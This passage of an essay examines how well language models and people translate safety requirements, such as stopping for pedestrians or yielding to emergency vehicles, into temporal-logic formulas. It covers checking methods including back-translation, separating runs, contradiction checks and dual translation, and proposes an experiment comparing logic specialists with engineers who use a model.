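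Most of these participants were members of the public who had just learned the notation and received a few dollars for taking part. Engineers who review a formula for a product they know should do better. But the tendency to approve is worrying, because reviews are mainly meant to catch formulas that permit something dangerous. Siu and colleagues also found 25 papers that described formal specifications as interpretable, but none of the papers had tested this claim on people.

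Training reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) gave exercises to students on a logic course and to 29 researchers with experience of LTL, and found misconceptions in both groups. They began the study after a speaker at a robotics talk made a mistake while introducing LTL and nobody in the audience noticed. Participants made the most errors when translating English into LTL and, according to Siu and colleagues, tended to do well when translating LTL into English. This supports letting a machine write the formula and a person check it, as long as the check doesn't encourage the person simply to agree.

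*Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) reports a study in which people with no training in logic did well at using an interface to write and interpret short temporal queries about a simulated driver. Their most common mistakes were confusing "behind" with "in front of" and ignoring constraints on the rest of the run. However, describing one kind of behaviour is easier than judging whether every behaviour a formula permits is safe.

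### Translating the formula back

Bayat and colleagues use fixed rules to turn each formula back into English, then ask the user to confirm the result before the software builds a controller. A language model might turn G(p → F s) back into "the vehicle stops when it detects a pedestrian", which sounds natural but hides the fact that the formula sets no deadline for stopping. Fixed rules give something like "always, if a pedestrian is detected, then eventually the vehicle is stopped". This version includes the word "eventually", but the user still has to realise that it allows a delay of an hour.

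Back-translation works best for errors that sound wrong when written out. If a model reversed the implication and wrote G(s → p), the user would read that whenever the vehicle is stopped, a pedestrian is detected. The user would object because a parked car is stopped even when no pedestrian is detected. Back-translation works less well for omissions, such as the missing ban on manual override, because nothing in the text looks wrong.

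### Showing runs that separate the readings

A concrete run is easier to judge than a formula. To distinguish the eventual reading from the three-second one, software can look for a run that satisfies only one of them and present it as a question: "The vehicle detects a pedestrian at second 0 and stops at second 10. Is that acceptable?" A road-safety engineer can answer without knowing formal logic. This also addresses the tendency to approve, because the engineer is judging a particular event rather than somebody's work.

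*Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) translates the dangerous situations in a standard for automated driving into temporal logic. It reports that a tool generating example runs for a draft formula helped the team refine its formulas, even though its members had a background in logic.

The measured benefit is small so far when language models judge the runs. NeuroSTAR was between 1.6 and 5.4 percentage points more accurate than single prompts to the same models on three of its four cleaned benchmarks, and 0.7 points less accurate on the fourth. The method may help more when the judge is the person who wrote the requirement, who knows things that are not in the sentence.

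A separating run can only expose differences between proposed readings, so it cannot reveal a fault that every candidate shares. Asking for more candidates is of limited help. Sosso and colleagues had Claude list all admissible readings of problems for which its earlier specification had not matched the reference. Of the 24 problems with sound references, the list contained a match for only nine.

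The choice of runs also matters. For the driving law, which has no reference formulas, Saha and colleagues showed reviewers the shortest run that broke each formula and asked whether it also broke the law. The reviewers said it did for 89 of 106 formulas. This checks whether a formula is too strict, but a formula can pass and still permit illegal driving.

NeuroSTAR's showcase example has this weakness. Drivers in Virginia must pull over for an approaching emergency vehicle "as quickly as traffic and highway conditions permit" and stay there until it has passed. NeuroSTAR's formula uses F ("eventually") for the first part, so the driver can pull over at any later time, and the duty to wait ends once the emergency vehicle has gone. A driver who blocks an ambulance for several kilometres and parks at the roadside an hour later therefore satisfies the formula. Reviewers could discover this only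 from a run that the formula permits. A useful set of questions needs both permitted and forbidden runs, preferably ones close to the boundary between them.

### Checking for contradictions and trivial truths

Software can check without human help whether a set of formulas contradicts itself. Andresel and colleagues give this example:

- every request must be granted: G(request → F granted);
- requests will not be granted: G(not granted);
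- some request will be made: F request.

No run satisfies all three formulas, because the third requires a request at some moment, the first then requires a later grant, and the second forbids that grant. Without the third formula, a run with no requests satisfies the other two, so there is no contradiction. A conflict could be missed in the same way if the vehicle's requirements included a ban on stopping on a level crossing. The ban conflicts with the immediate reading only when the vehicle detects a pedestrian while on the crossing, so the solver will report that the requirements are consistent unless someone adds the assumption that this can happen.

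The check can also reveal bad translations. When Andresel and colleagues reworded the second requirement as "no request shall be granted", their system translated it as "there are no requests". The solver again found a contradiction, this time with the third formula, and its explanation identified the two conflicting formulas.

Another automatic test detects formulas that are true for trivial reasons. Some formulas hold on every possible run, as one of NeuroSTAR's translations of the driving law did. Others hold for a particular system only because the situation they describe never arises. For the pedestrian requirement, an engineer can use the verifier to try to prove G(not p), meaning that the vehicle never detects anyone. If the proof succeeds, the result about stopping is no evidence that the vehicle would stop for a pedestrian. The same check would catch an ACAS Xu query whose input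 conditions contradict one another.

These tests take little effort and every project should run them, but passing them is weak evidence that a formula is correct. In *NeuroNL2LTL*, 86.2% of all outputs were well formed, free of contradictions and not trivially true, but only 27.8% had the right meaning. So at least 58% of the outputs passed every automatic test but had the wrong meaning.

### Two independent translations

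Ma and colleagues had two people independently translate each requirement. Software can then compare the two formulas and, if they differ, produce a run that satisfies only one of them for the requirement's author to judge. This method takes about twice as much expert time as a single translation, but it can reveal an ambiguity that neither person noticed, since each may see only one meaning.

Two people translating the same requirement can make the same mistake, especially if they learned temporal logic from the same course or neither knows the system. Two language models may share errors for similar reasons. Agreement between two translations is therefore better evidence that they are correct when one comes from a logic specialist and the other from an engineer who knows the product and uses a language model to write the notation.

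Both translators should also choose their own basic terms. If someone gives them p as "pedestrian detected", they may agree on a formula that ignores undetected pedestrians. A term can also be too broad. A section of the Virginia law lists several kinds of aggressive driving, including speeding and following too closely. NeuroSTAR's list of terms, which a language model had written, contained "aggressive driving" as a single term, so the formula became "never drive aggressively". The translation is faithful, but it leaves all the difficult decisions to whoever programs the detector for aggressive driving. Newcomb and Ochoa also found that badly formulated terms were one of the most common faults, and they suggest that engineers define the terms before the model writes any formulas.

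### How far experts can be replaced

Knowing the notation is the easiest part of the expert's work to replace. Models already translate many real requirements correctly, they are improving, and software can catch malformed formulas. But the best error rate in Newcomb and Ochoa's test was 17%, which is far too high for a safety requirement that nobody checks.

Experts also decide how much delay is acceptable, which exceptions apply, and whether "detected" is good enough. As with the network properties and the fields in FRET, these decisions depend on knowledge of the system and sometimes on authority to accept a risk. A logic specialist often has neither. An engineer who has both could make the decisions by judging whether runs are acceptable, while a model writes the formula. This combination might match or outperform a specialist on routine requirements, but none of these studies tests it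 on safety requirements. Bayat and colleagues' system asks the user to confirm each formula, but they leave measuring the effect of that step to future work.

A direct comparison could settle the matter. Researchers would collect requirements from real safety projects whose authors are still available. Before anyone writes a formula, each author would label a set of runs as acceptable or not, including borderline ones, and the researchers would keep these labels hidden. Logic specialists would then formalise the requirements by hand, while engineers without training in logic would use a current model with back-translation and separating runs. The model alone would serve as a baseline.

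The main measure should be how often a formula permits a run that the author had labelled unacceptable, because that error leads to a false assurance of safety. Rejecting acceptable runs matters less and should be counted separately. The researchers should also plant some faulty formulas to see whether each group's checks catch them. If the groups work on different requirements, the experiment would need about 430 requirements per group to reliably tell a 5% error rate from a 10% one. The tests on real requirements so far have used 15 and 112.

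If the engineers' formulas permitted no more unacceptable runs than the specialists' did, projects could reserve specialists for unusual cases. If both groups' formulas permitted the same unacceptable runs, the cause would probably be the wording of the requirements or the choice of terms, which neither more training in logic nor a better model would fix.
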